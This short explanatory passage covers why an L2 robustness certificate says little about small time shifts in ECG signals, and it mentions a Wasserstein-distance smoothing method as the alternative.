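An L2 certificate also guarantees little about other kinds of change. A radius of 1.9 would let every sample of a 9,000-sample ECG move by only 0.02, so delaying a heartbeat slightly can exceed the radius even if the trace looks almost the same. For such changes, Wang, Xiong and Lou adapted a form of smoothing from image research that certifies robustness within a Wasserstein distance instead.
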